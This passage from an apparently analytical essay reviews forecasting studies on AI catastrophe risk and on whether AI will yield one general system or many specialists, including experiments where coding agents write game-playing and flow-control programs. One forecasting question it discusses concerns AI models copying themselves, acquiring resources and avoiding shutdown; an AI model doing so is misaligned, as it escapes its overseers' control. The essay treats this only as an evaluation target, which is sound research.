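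A crux that scores 5% can still have a substantial likelihood ratio. In the example, the reassuring event is five times as probable if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. The score is low because the event will probably not happen, and its absence is weak evidence. By the same formula, for someone at even odds, the common indicator invented earlier scores 3.5% of the maximum and the rare one 6.8%. The rare indicator is worth only about twice as much on average, although its likelihood ratio is more than seven times the common one's.

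The example is typical of the best the study found. Participants' own most informative questions scored a median of 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. The best single question for each group as a whole scored lower, with medians of 2.4% and 1.2% respectively.

The percentages don't show how much the absolute values differ. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% is already so nearly certain that they can expect to gain only 0.011 bits of information from learning the true answer. They also can't consistently expect to change their mind by much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that their estimate would end up above 1%, it should already be above 0.1%.

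### Value of discrimination

The answer to a question can inform two people and still leave them disagreeing as much as before. The value of discrimination measures how much the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement. It is positive for a "convergent" crux, which should reduce disagreement, and negative for a "divergent" one, which should increase it.

In an ideal case, two people agree about what an event would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen. Suppose Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused an enormous burst of economic growth by 2030, and both would go below 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks the burst has a 1% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. They will almost agree about extinction once they know whether the burst happened, and the crux achieves 99% of the maximum.

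The study's best convergent crux fell far short of this. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This question, in one of its two versions, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median score, whom they call Blake and Yael.

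| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability that METR finds the abilities | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Belief if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Belief if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combine the two probabilities into one, 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. Weighted by that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, adding what each person would gain by adopting the other's belief if the other were right. On that scale the fall is 5.35%, which they convert to 1.2 points.

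The table shows a less impressive result than "closing 5% of the gap" suggests. Blake's forecast hardly changes in either case. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, the pair will disagree more than they do now, so all the convergence comes from the case in which METR doesn't find them and Yael becomes less worried. But Yael doesn't expect to become less worried on average, because anyone with consistent beliefs who expected to be less worried later should be less worried now. Using Yael's own 31.5% probability of a positive finding, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today. The 5% appears only because the formula gives weight to Blake's opinion that a positive finding is unlikely.

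The same arithmetic explains the strongest divergent crux, whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. One concerned participant's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.0000001% either way, and the sceptic gave the researchers only a 1% chance of halving theirs. The pair should therefore expect the answer to be no, which would widen the gap between their estimates.

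### What carries over to one AI or many

The 5% figure doesn't transfer to the question of one superintelligence or many specialised systems, because it measures a disagreement about catastrophe between people who mostly agreed that very capable AI would come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Someone who believed in the anti-singularity would presumably give a much lower number. The sceptics' main reasons for optimism were that killing everyone is hard, that people would respond to early dangers, and that 2100 is too soon. They expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected it in 2045.

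The low scores of particular questions don't carry over to this debate either. Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and whether AI would by itself write review articles for respected journals and apps that reach Apple's top ten. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe. Such achievements are more directly connected to the existence of general intelligence, so their zero scores on catastrophe are weak evidence that they have no bearing on it. There is also more uncertainty for evidence to resolve. *The Anti-Singularity* ranks its two worlds close enough that a reader might start near even odds, and at even odds a decisive answer would provide one full bit of information.

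The study's difficulties are more likely to carry over. One is that people can take the same words to describe different events. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when told an AI will "resist shutdown", a person who fears AI may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that only technically fits the wording. A question about whether "one AI" runs most of an industry would have the same problem, because a believer in the singularity would picture one mind, while a believer in the anti-singularity would picture many separate tools that share a login.

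Each group also relied on its own authorities. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would come to give extinction at least a 5% chance. For the concerned group, it was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. These choices are reasonable, because people whose judgement one trusts have probably learned something if they change their minds. But the questions are no use as indicators, because they don't specify what evidence would change those people's minds.

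The forecasts were also unstable. Two of the questions were about a pair of AI disasters, the second worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, assuming these disasters happened raised the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, it lowered the median to 17%. The wording may account for part of this difference. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, and people can weigh these effects differently from one week to the next. Christiano's practice of writing down beforehand how a result will change his beliefs is of little use if thinking for longer would reverse the answer.

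### Conditional trees

The Institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), began with interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described an event, usually by 2030, that would change that probability substantially. The event had to be at least 10% likely. Most then named a further event for about 2050 and another for about 2070, each time assuming the earlier ones had occurred. The result is a tree of possible futures with a probability on every branch.

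Question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, filtered these by spending a minute on each. After a later addition, they studied 13 of the questions for about 20 minutes each, along with ten of the most popular AI questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold. On average, the questions drawn from the interviews for 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones for the same period (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

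Although the average interview question for 2030 was worth nine times as much as the average popular question, it was still worth only 1.2% of the maximum. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess were worth almost nothing, perhaps because people forecast such things out of interest in the topics themselves. The comparison also favoured the interviews, because the same eight people had helped choose which interview questions went forward, whereas the researchers chose the rival questions for their popularity. The researchers made the test somewhat fairer by including two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the filter, and both scored poorly with the superforecasters.

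With eight raters, one person can determine a result. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut a large share of some country's people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, or housing and jobs. It scored 3.6% of the maximum on average, but one rater accounted for most of that. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said that its happening would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. Three of the other raters would not have changed their estimates.

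McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, each of whom answered a few of the questions. For these experts, questions about 2050 to 2070 were worth an average of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with only 0.6% for questions about 2030. The difference was statistically significant despite the small sample. If the same holds for the question of one AI or many, the best indicators will arrive decades later than forecasters would like, although people who expect very rapid progress would choose much earlier dates.

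Unlike the adversarial collaboration, the study also asked how several answers would count together. Seven superforecasters gave a probability of extinction for each of the 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its present level if all four turned out badly, and fall to 0.3 times its present level if none did. Asking about combinations directly avoids the mistake of multiplying likelihood ratios that are not independent. But each added question doubles the number of combinations, so ten questions would need 1,024 forecasts from each person.

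### A question about an arms race

One of the 75 questions, NG30, comes close to asking whether a single power will lead. It came from an interviewee who worried that a belief in "winner takes all" would start an arms race with no clear winner. The question writers allowed two ways the answer could be yes by 2030.

In the version about states, the American and Chinese governments would each invest at least 0.5% of their country's output in AI research over some two-year period. Joint American-Chinese papers would fall to half their 2022 share, and the smaller economy would be at least 70% the size of the larger. In the version about companies, private investment in AI would reach 0.5% of world output in 2030, and the second most valuable technology company would be worth at least 70% as much as the most valuable.

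| | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes | 39% | 38% |
| Belief in extinction after yes, relative to now | 1.0 times | 1.1 times |
| Share of maximum value of information | 0.26% | 0.37% |

The two camps gave almost the same probability, and neither expected the answer to change their estimates of extinction risk much, although only four experts rated the question. Some people think a race makes developers careless, while others may consider several rivals safer than one dominant power, and the two effects could cancel out.

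A question that is of little use for forecasting extinction might be more useful for forecasting dominance. Suppose someone who thinks the singularity and the anti-singularity equally likely gives a yes a 50% probability in the anti-singularity and 28% in the singularity. Their overall probability of a yes is then 39%, the same as the superforecasters' figure. The question would be worth 3.7% of the maximum, ten times what it was worth to the experts for forecasting extinction. The 50% and 28% are invented, but they show why a ranking of questions from one dispute can't be used in another.

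NG30 would still need rewriting. A technology company's value reflects its phone and advertising sales as well as its AI, so two companies of equal value could have very unequal models. Equality in 2030 would also be weak evidence of what happens after a company automates its research. And a yes would be evidence against a single dominant power but not against general intelligence, since each rival might have its own general system.

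### Rivals who agree about the next few years

Another pair of opposing forecasts, both published in April 2025, also yielded no near-term disagreement. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, compares AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects spread gradually as people learned to use them. In July 2025, members of the two teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement of what they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk.

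The statement depends on the idea of "strong AGI", which the two teams define as an AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect research to speed up only moderately before then, because when AI takes over one part of a project, some other part will limit the pace. Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's team considered this a close call. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, and two colleagues gave 2033 and 2035.

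Both teams also thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and no one on either team would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. A forecaster who saw high benchmark scores alongside failures at simple tasks would therefore have learned almost nothing about which team was right.

The teams disagree about what the scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think many benchmarks don't measure what they appear to, so an AI could be superhuman at a test of software repairs and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo's team accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. In principle, this disagreement could be tested by tracking how much paid work AI can take over as its scores rise. Alice and Bob, by contrast, agreed on what the evidence would mean and disagreed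 only about whether it would appear.

The underlying dispute is about mechanism. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's team, describes the biggest disagreement as "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks arguments about the limits of present systems will no longer matter after that. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that better design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a shortage of real-world data. They also say their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. Few others in these disputes have committed themselves so clearly, but the test is so close to the outcome being forecast that it can give little advance warning.

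Neither team holds the anti-singularity view. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest, because they think strong AGI will require a feedback loop with the world and can't come simply from making language models bigger in a lab. That is similar to the claim that hard problems can be solved only by trial and error. But they expect AI eventually to automate most cognitive tasks, with people still controlling the systems and deciding how to use them.

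Both teams forecast that a single AI system could reach expert level on all those benchmarks without separate tuning for each task. Because both expected this, the result would have a likelihood ratio of about one between them. It would bear more on the anti-singularity, because someone who believes that ability is always local should have given it a lower probability, particularly if the tests are as different as graduate-level questions and software engineering. It is hard to say how much lower, because that person could reply, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, that a test is an easier environment than the world.

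The joint statement in Asterisk ends with a call for metrics that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives, and its signatories said they were working on some. Six months later, *The Anti-Singularity* listed nearly the same request first among its open questions.

### Does a good record justify trust in the long run?

If two theories agree about the near future, we can't use their predictions for that period to determine which is right. But their supporters will differ in forecasting skill, and this can mislead us into trusting the long-run picture of whichever side has been more accurate so far.

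Short-run forecasts of AI can be quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median survey forecasts with AI's actual scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. But people can forecast a benchmark a year ahead by extending its trend, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

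In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts predicted 2030. It happened in 2025. The experts were closer, and they had also given the higher estimate of the risk of extinction. A reader might reasonably trust them more about the speed of progress, but their better forecast is much weaker evidence for their extinction estimate. The sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 both thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, yet their estimates of the risk from it differed by a factor of two hundred.

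In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave 10%. If AI did so, the result would favour the sceptics as forecasters by two to one, although they were not more optimistic about AI's abilities in general. The result would barely have changed how likely either group thought a catastrophe was.

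A forecaster's track record is stronger evidence for their long-run theory if the theory produced the forecasts. Suppose forecasters mostly extend trends, so that one with a correct theory has a 70% chance of beating a rival over two years and one with a wrong theory has a 60% chance. A win then raises belief in the winner's theory from 50% to only 54%. If the theory itself generated the forecasts, the chances might be 80% and 30%, and a win would raise belief to 73%.

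Most evidence about forecasting skill also covers short periods. In the competitions that made superforecasters' reputations, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by their co-author Philip Tetlock in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some political questions, although they were much less accurate than they were over two years or less. Nobody has a comparable record for technologies that might remake the world, because there have been too few of them.

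The most demanding kind of record is a detailed story written years ahead. It tests a theory better than a single benchmark does because its author has to say how one development leads to another. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* presents Kokotajlo's assessment of *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he wrote in August 2021. One weakness is that he is grading his own work and can read vague passages generously. More importantly, the story stops in 2026, so it covers only years before AI takes over AI research, when Kokotajlo's team and Kapoor and Narayanan expect much the same thing. Even a perfect score would mainly confirm the part of his picture that Kapoor and Narayanan share.

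## Programs written by coding agents in place of trained networks

The work that prompted *The Anti-Singularity* began as a side project in software testing. Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, a library that runs simulated environments such as Atari games for AI research, and wanted to check that the games behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much computing power, so Weng asked a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs by itself) to write ordinary programs that could play the games. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4. Weng reported in a May 2026 blog post, *Learning Beyond Gradients*, that some of the programs played as well as neural networks trained for the purpose.

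Researchers usually train machines to play such games with deep reinforcement learning. A neural network chooses the moves, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make moves that led to reward more likely. In Weng's alternative, "heuristic learning", the agent studies a program's failures, edits the code and runs it again, without training a network or changing the language model's weights.

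Programs made of hand-written rules are an old idea, and Weng thinks they failed mainly because they were hard to maintain. A rule added to fix one case would break another, and eventually nobody dared delete anything. A coding agent makes this maintenance much easier. It can also turn each past success into a test and rerun the tests after every edit, whereas a network that learns something new often loses what it learned before.

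### The loop in Breakout

Weng first asked only for a strategy that solved Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The result was mediocre, and the low score didn't show whether the program had misread the controls, lost track of the ball or followed a bad plan. Weng then asked Codex to work in a cycle: probe the controls and the screen, write code to locate the objects, write a policy (the procedure that chooses each move), play full games, inspect the failures on video, edit the policy, and finally simplify the code and check that the score had not dropped.

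Codex first found which actions moved the paddle left and right. It located the ball and paddle in the image by colour, then searched the game's 128 bytes of memory for the ones that tracked their positions. An early program, which moved the paddle to where it expected the ball to land, scored 99. A later version scored 387, and three further changes raised the score to the maximum.

| Score before | Fault | Change | Score after |
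|---|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks | After a long spell without points, shift the paddle's target to knock the ball off its path | 507 |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of such balls | 839 |
| 839 | Late in the game, the deliberate shift pulled the paddle away from the ball | Reduce the shift as the ball approaches, and allow for a one-step delay in the paddle | 864 |

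The score of 387 was misleading. The program already returned the ball very well, but it could do so forever without hitting another brick. Weng thinks a human programmer might have kept improving its accuracy instead of fixing this problem. The program gained the last 25 points only after many failed attempts. The final version scored 864 in all three of its test games.

Codex then adapted the program to use only the screen image. This version scored 864 after seven games and about 14,500 steps of play, but Weng warns against describing that as learning Breakout from scratch. The agent had already worked out the strategy and only needed to replace the part that read the positions.

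Codex used a similar process to get a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to walk. It started with a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,300, and tuning raised the score to about 3,200. Codex then added a planner that tried dozens of small variations a few steps ahead and chose the best. This raised the score above 6,000, which is in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. However, the planner tested its variations in a copy of the physics simulator, which many trained networks don't use when they act.

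### The Atari batch

To test whether the method worked beyond a few good examples, Weng applied it to all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. In one version of each game the agent could read the game's memory, and in the other it saw only the screen. Three attempts at each version made 342 runs in total. Every run used the same written instructions except for the game, version and attempt number, and nobody gave the agent hints during a run. The instructions forbade the agent to train a neural network or read the games' source code.

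Weng compared the agent-written programs with two implementations of PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, using the median human-normalised score across games. On this scale, 1 is the level of a human reference player.

| | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, screen only | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex, game memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | Clearly lower | 0.88 |
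| PPO, CleanRL | Clearly lower | 0.92 |

The agent's programs improved much faster at first, but PPO had overtaken them by 10 million steps. Codex's median is 0.83 when the better version of each game is counted, against 0.80 and 0.98 for the two PPO implementations. Its median rises to 1.18 when only the best of six runs at each game is counted. That figure indicates what the method can reach, but a single run would probably score lower. Results also differed widely between games. The programs did relatively well at Tennis, Bowling and Skiing, while PPO was far stronger at Assault, Road Runner and Video Pinball.

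These figures count only steps of play and leave out the computing that GPT-5.4 needed to read logs, watch videos and write code, as Weng acknowledges. An Atari step takes very little computing, so an agent that saves a million steps by thinking for hours might use more computing overall than a PPO network. The figures also don't account for what each learner knew at the start. A PPO network begins with no knowledge of balls or paddles, while GPT-5.4 had learned about geometry and programming, and probably about Atari games, during its training. Some of the speed that *The Anti-Singularity* might credit to local trial and error therefore came from general knowledge.

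### Limits of the method

Weng's clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to make a long series of exact movements before earning any points. One run scored 400, but it did so by replaying a fixed route of 86 actions, with almost no response to what happened on the screen. Weng thinks ordinary conditional rules are the wrong kind of program for this game, and that a better one would need reusable action sequences, a long-term memory and ways to resume a plan after a mistake.

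Image recognition is another limit. Weng could not imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, by writing Python code without a neural network. The game programs avoid this difficulty because they can find a ball or a monster with a few colour thresholds.

The code also eventually becomes too tangled for the agent to edit safely, unless the agent regularly replaces piles of patches with simpler code. Weng uses "coupling complexity" for the number of interdependent rules, states, tests and past constraints that an agent must take into account when it makes a change. Length is a poor guide to this complexity, since a tidy program of 500 lines may be easy to maintain, while one of 80 lines in which everything affects everything else may be nearly impossible.

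Because of these limits, Weng expects a combination of methods. In a robot, for example, small neural networks would handle perception, and maintained programs would deal with new experience and safety limits. A language model would supervise the programs and periodically learn from the data they collected. *The Anti-Singularity* adopts the many local programs but not the last step, in which a general model learns what the specialists have learned.

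### Fluids and text games

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, July 2026) made a stricter comparison. Active flow control means influencing a moving fluid, for example with small jets that reduce drag. The simulations are slow, so saving steps matters more than in Atari. The coding agents had the same number of simulated steps as the reinforcement-learning algorithms, including steps spent on attempts they abandoned. They were also not allowed to copy the simulator to look ahead, as Weng's Ant program did.

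Across 13 problems, the agents' programs beat the best trained network on eight, matched it on two and lost on three. In a simulation of turbulent flow through a channel, the program reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the network. In a simulation of flow past a cylinder, the program did slightly worse than the best network over the standard 80 steps. When the researchers extended the test to 400 steps, the program and one of the two trained networks remained stable, but the other network lost control.

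The researchers also reported part of the cost that Weng left out. Model fees for Codex, now running on GPT-5.5, averaged $11.90 per problem. That is cheap for a controller that matches the best alternative, though the fees don't show how much computing went into training GPT-5.5.

In March 2026, before Weng's post, a Google DeepMind team used a similar method to stop a language model from making illegal moves in games (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026, *AutoHarness*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model that had made illegal moves in 78% of its losses in one chess competition. The team had Flash write code to check its own moves and revise the code after each error. Flash eventually made no illegal moves in tests of 145 text-based games. With this code, it won 56% and lost 38% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games.

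For 16 one-player games, Flash then wrote complete programs that could play without consulting a language model. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 did better in five of the games and the programs in only three, but the programs had a higher average because they won by larger margins. Testing GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

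Because of that difference in price, even a superintelligence has a reason to write local programs. This is another reason the number of such programs in use is a poor guide to the limits of intelligence.

### Competing with human programmers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, tested heuristic learning against programs written by people. Every year the organisers of a competition at Tsinghua University invent a new game, and contestants write programs to play it. The researchers' benchmark, AAArena, uses 12 of these games and 1,920 archived programs. In October 2026 they reported results for seven configurations, each consisting of a language model and the software that runs it. Each agent received the rules and one mid-ranked program written by a person. It could then request 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and 16 evaluations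 against all the opponents.

A configuration took first place in a game if its program was rated higher than any human program against a fixed set of opponents. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, took first place in six games. GPT6-sol and GLM-5.3 each did so in four, and the weakest configuration, LongCat 2.0, in one. No configuration took first place in the other six games. The agents could see their results against these opponents while they worked, so the ratings don't show how well their programs would do against new opponents.

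Agents came first less often in games with longer rules. The researchers rewrote all the rules in one formal language and counted the elements in each game's rules, which ranged from 1,127 to 6,368. At least one agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. If the six successes were scattered at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Stronger competition could also explain the difference, since the games with longer rules had an average of 222 human programs to beat, and the others had 98. Short rules don't make a game easy, since Go has only 501 elements by the same count.

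We would expect present models to struggle with games that have more special details to master, whether AI leads to one superintelligence or to many specialised systems. It would be more informative to see whether models can handle more of these details as they improve. Opus 5.5 was the only configuration to win Snake Go and Lost Space, which suggests that they can, but one set of results can't show how far this will continue.

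The agents in AAArena improved their programs by trial and error. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and commanding heroes, GLM-5.3 raised its program from 41st place to 2nd. Its largest gain, from 14th to 3rd, came from concentrating upgrades on two heroes. Two other changes dropped the program to 46th and 43rd, and each time GLM-5.3 returned to its best version. This resembles natural selection, except that the agent could also study detailed match recordings to see why a program lost. When the researchers replaced the recordings with a report of only whether the program had won, GLM-5.3 finished lower in all three games they tested, falling from 1st to 11th in Pac-Man.

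Extra attempts did little to make up for a weaker model. GLM-5.3 received three times the usual budget in four games where it had done badly.

| Game | GLM-5.3, usual budget | GLM-5.3, triple budget | Opus 5.5, usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | 17th | 17th | 10th |
| Miracle | 26th | 19th | 6th |
| LOTA | 22nd | 22nd | 15th |
| AntWar2 | 9th | 6th | 5th |

Opus 5.5 did better in every case, with a third as many matches as the other model. The two models ran in different software, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But if progress depended mainly on the number of trials, the other model's extra matches should have closed more of the gap.

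### Many programs with one author

These experiments partly support *The Anti-Singularity*. The knowledge ends up in many small programs, each useless outside its own task. The program for Breakout can't reduce drag or play Dorado, but neither can a network trained on Breakout with PPO. Heuristic learning still produces specialists, but now a general model writes them.

Weng's 342 runs needed only one set of instructions, and very similar methods worked for walking robots, fluids and strategy games. This is a small version of the mixed case, in which one general system builds the specialists. The quality of the specialists also depended heavily on which agent wrote them. Garnier and colleagues gave four agents the same instructions and budget on seven of the flow-control problems. The average normalised score was 1.13 for Codex and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

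The earlier defence, that a builder of specialists may be just another specialist, applies here too. All of these tasks involve writing code and receiving a quick automatic score, which is the kind of work that AI companies train coding agents to do. The same model might be much less useful in a field where one trial takes a year and nobody agrees on how to score it. Success at more games would do little to settle whether the model is a specialist. Changes in how the programs are built, as models improve and tasks accumulate, could be better evidence.

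### Do stronger models need less task-specific code?

If general intelligence exists, better models should need less help designed for each kind of task; otherwise, each field should continue to need its own specialised tools. The evidence depends on whether one counts the code that helps the model work or the code that the model produces.

The helping code is usually called a harness, an outer program that tells a model when to plan, try again or consult another copy of itself. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four elaborate harnesses for machine-learning competitions with one long session of a simple coding agent, using the same models, hardware and 24-hour time limit. With the model GLM 5.2, the simple agent won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best elaborate harness. None of the four was significantly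 better than the simple agent with any of the strongest models tested. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one harness did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Other comparisons also suggest that harnesses help stronger models less. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a full-featured harness outperformed a minimal one at repairing software faults by about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max, but by only 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and raised its average score by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were smaller when the model being helped was stronger.

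The programs that models produce show the opposite trend. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study inspired by Weng's post, gave four agents 128 rounds of play in each of 16 simulated tasks. Some tasks mainly required the agent to adjust the numbers in a simple controller, while harder ones required it to build something new, such as a way to find the road in an image or a memory of where a key was. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5's chosen programs had an average of 30 functions and 68 branches, compared with 5 and 22 for the much less successful DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made more structural changes to its programs than GPT-5.5 did (132 compared with 37), but only 3% of them produced a new best score, compared with 41% of GPT-5.5's.

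Stronger models seem to need less guidance, but they write more elaborate programs when a task calls for them. The more elaborate programs are consistent with both the singularity and the anti-singularity, as the mixed case shows. The decline of harnesses favours the singularity somewhat, because hand-designed knowledge of a field is becoming less useful. Someone who gave this decline an 80% probability in the singularity and 50% in the anti-singularity would move from even odds to a 62% probability of the singularity.

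There are reasons to put the two probabilities closer together. A model that already solves most of a test has less room to improve, so a harness can appear to lose value because the test is too easy. Brilliantov and colleagues attribute their result partly to training that taught models to do what harnesses used to do for them, and that knowledge may have moved into the model without becoming more general. Outside code might also keep some of its value indefinitely. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model that can carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure by itself.

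### Do programs transfer between tasks?

In the singularity, we would expect each new task to take less work as a general system reused what it had learned, whereas in the anti-singularity the hundredth field should take about as much work as the first. The evidence so far comes mostly from closely related tasks.

Garnier and colleagues tried three of their programs on harder versions of the same problems. One, which controlled the flow past a cylinder, scored −0.62 unchanged on a faster flow and 0.24 after some further search. Another, which controlled heat in a fluid, transferred better, scoring 0.50 unchanged and 0.69 after adaptation.

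In the most revealing case, a program controlled five jets to smooth the waves on a thin film of liquid running down a surface. It measured the shape of each wave upstream and waited for the wave to arrive before firing a jet. For a version with ten jets, the agent kept this plan and changed only four numbers, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 rounds of simulation, the adapted program beat the best trained network. The principle behind the program therefore held beyond its original setting, though it still applied only to waves in a film.

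Lou and colleagues wrote a separate checker for every game, even when two games were variants of each other. In the board game Breakthrough, Flash needed 2 learning steps for the standard version and 136 for a smaller board. Luck in the search may explain some of this difference, but the gap shows that one can assume little about transfer between two tasks just because they are similar.

The skill of building such programs might carry over between distant fields. A test could give one agent a hundred unfamiliar tasks and let it keep a library of its earlier code, while a second agent starts each task with an empty library. If the first agent needed less and less search as it went on, it would be accumulating knowledge across fields. The tasks would have to be new to the underlying model, because otherwise both agents might succeed from memory.

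Lou and colleagues hope to build such a library and to train the language model on the specialists it has written, so that the whole system improves itself. If this training made the model better at unrelated games, that would be much stronger evidence for the singularity than a collection of successful specialists, because it would show that what the model learned in each local setting was general.

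### Does upkeep grow faster than ability?

Weng's worry about tangled code suggests another test. Suppose a system contains 100 rules and any two of them might conflict. An agent that changes the system carelessly has 4,950 pairs to check. Doubling the number of rules raises this to 19,900, about four times as many. But if the agent can sort the 100 rules into ten separate modules of ten, it has only 450 pairs of rules inside the modules and 45 pairs of modules to check, or 495 in total. Doubling the number of modules raises that total to 1,090, only 2.2 times as many.

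How fast upkeep grows therefore depends on whether a field can be divided into parts that rarely affect one another. *The Anti-Singularity* implies that important fields can't be divided this way, because their details interact without any overall structure. If so, upkeep should eventually outgrow the models' ability to do it, and large systems should break up into small ones with separate maintainers. In the singularity scenario, better models should instead find simpler descriptions of these fields and maintain larger systems.

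The experiments offer only hints about whether coding agents could maintain one large system for years. In AAArena, edits often made a program worse, and GLM-5.3 stopped improving in some games, but Yang and colleagues always kept the best version, so a bad edit did no lasting damage. A company that maintains a large system can't always return to an earlier version, because its customers may already depend on the latest changes. Each AAArena program also had to play only one game, and the rules never changed.

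A better test would have an agent maintain one system while people regularly added new tasks. The researchers would record how much work each addition took and how many old abilities it broke, then repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If additions took one model more and more work, that would be weak evidence for the anti-singularity, since every maintainer has some limit. The evidence would be much stronger if successive models differed greatly in ability but became overloaded at nearly the same system size.

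## Specialised systems against general models in contests

A contest scores a specialised system and a general model on the same problems and the same scale. One possible indicator is therefore how far a system built for a task beats the best general model, and how long that advantage lasts. The advantage should last in the anti-singularity, where all ability is adapted to some setting, but shrink in the singularity as general models improve.

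Specialisation can have a lasting advantage even if each specialist leads only briefly. Suppose general models gain 300 rating points with each generation, and specialising any of them for a task adds another 200. Every specialist will lose its lead to the next general model, but if people keep specialising the newest model, the best system of each generation will be a specialist. How much specialising adds, and whether that amount falls from one generation to the next, is therefore more informative than how long each specialist leads.

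### The 2024 programming Olympiad

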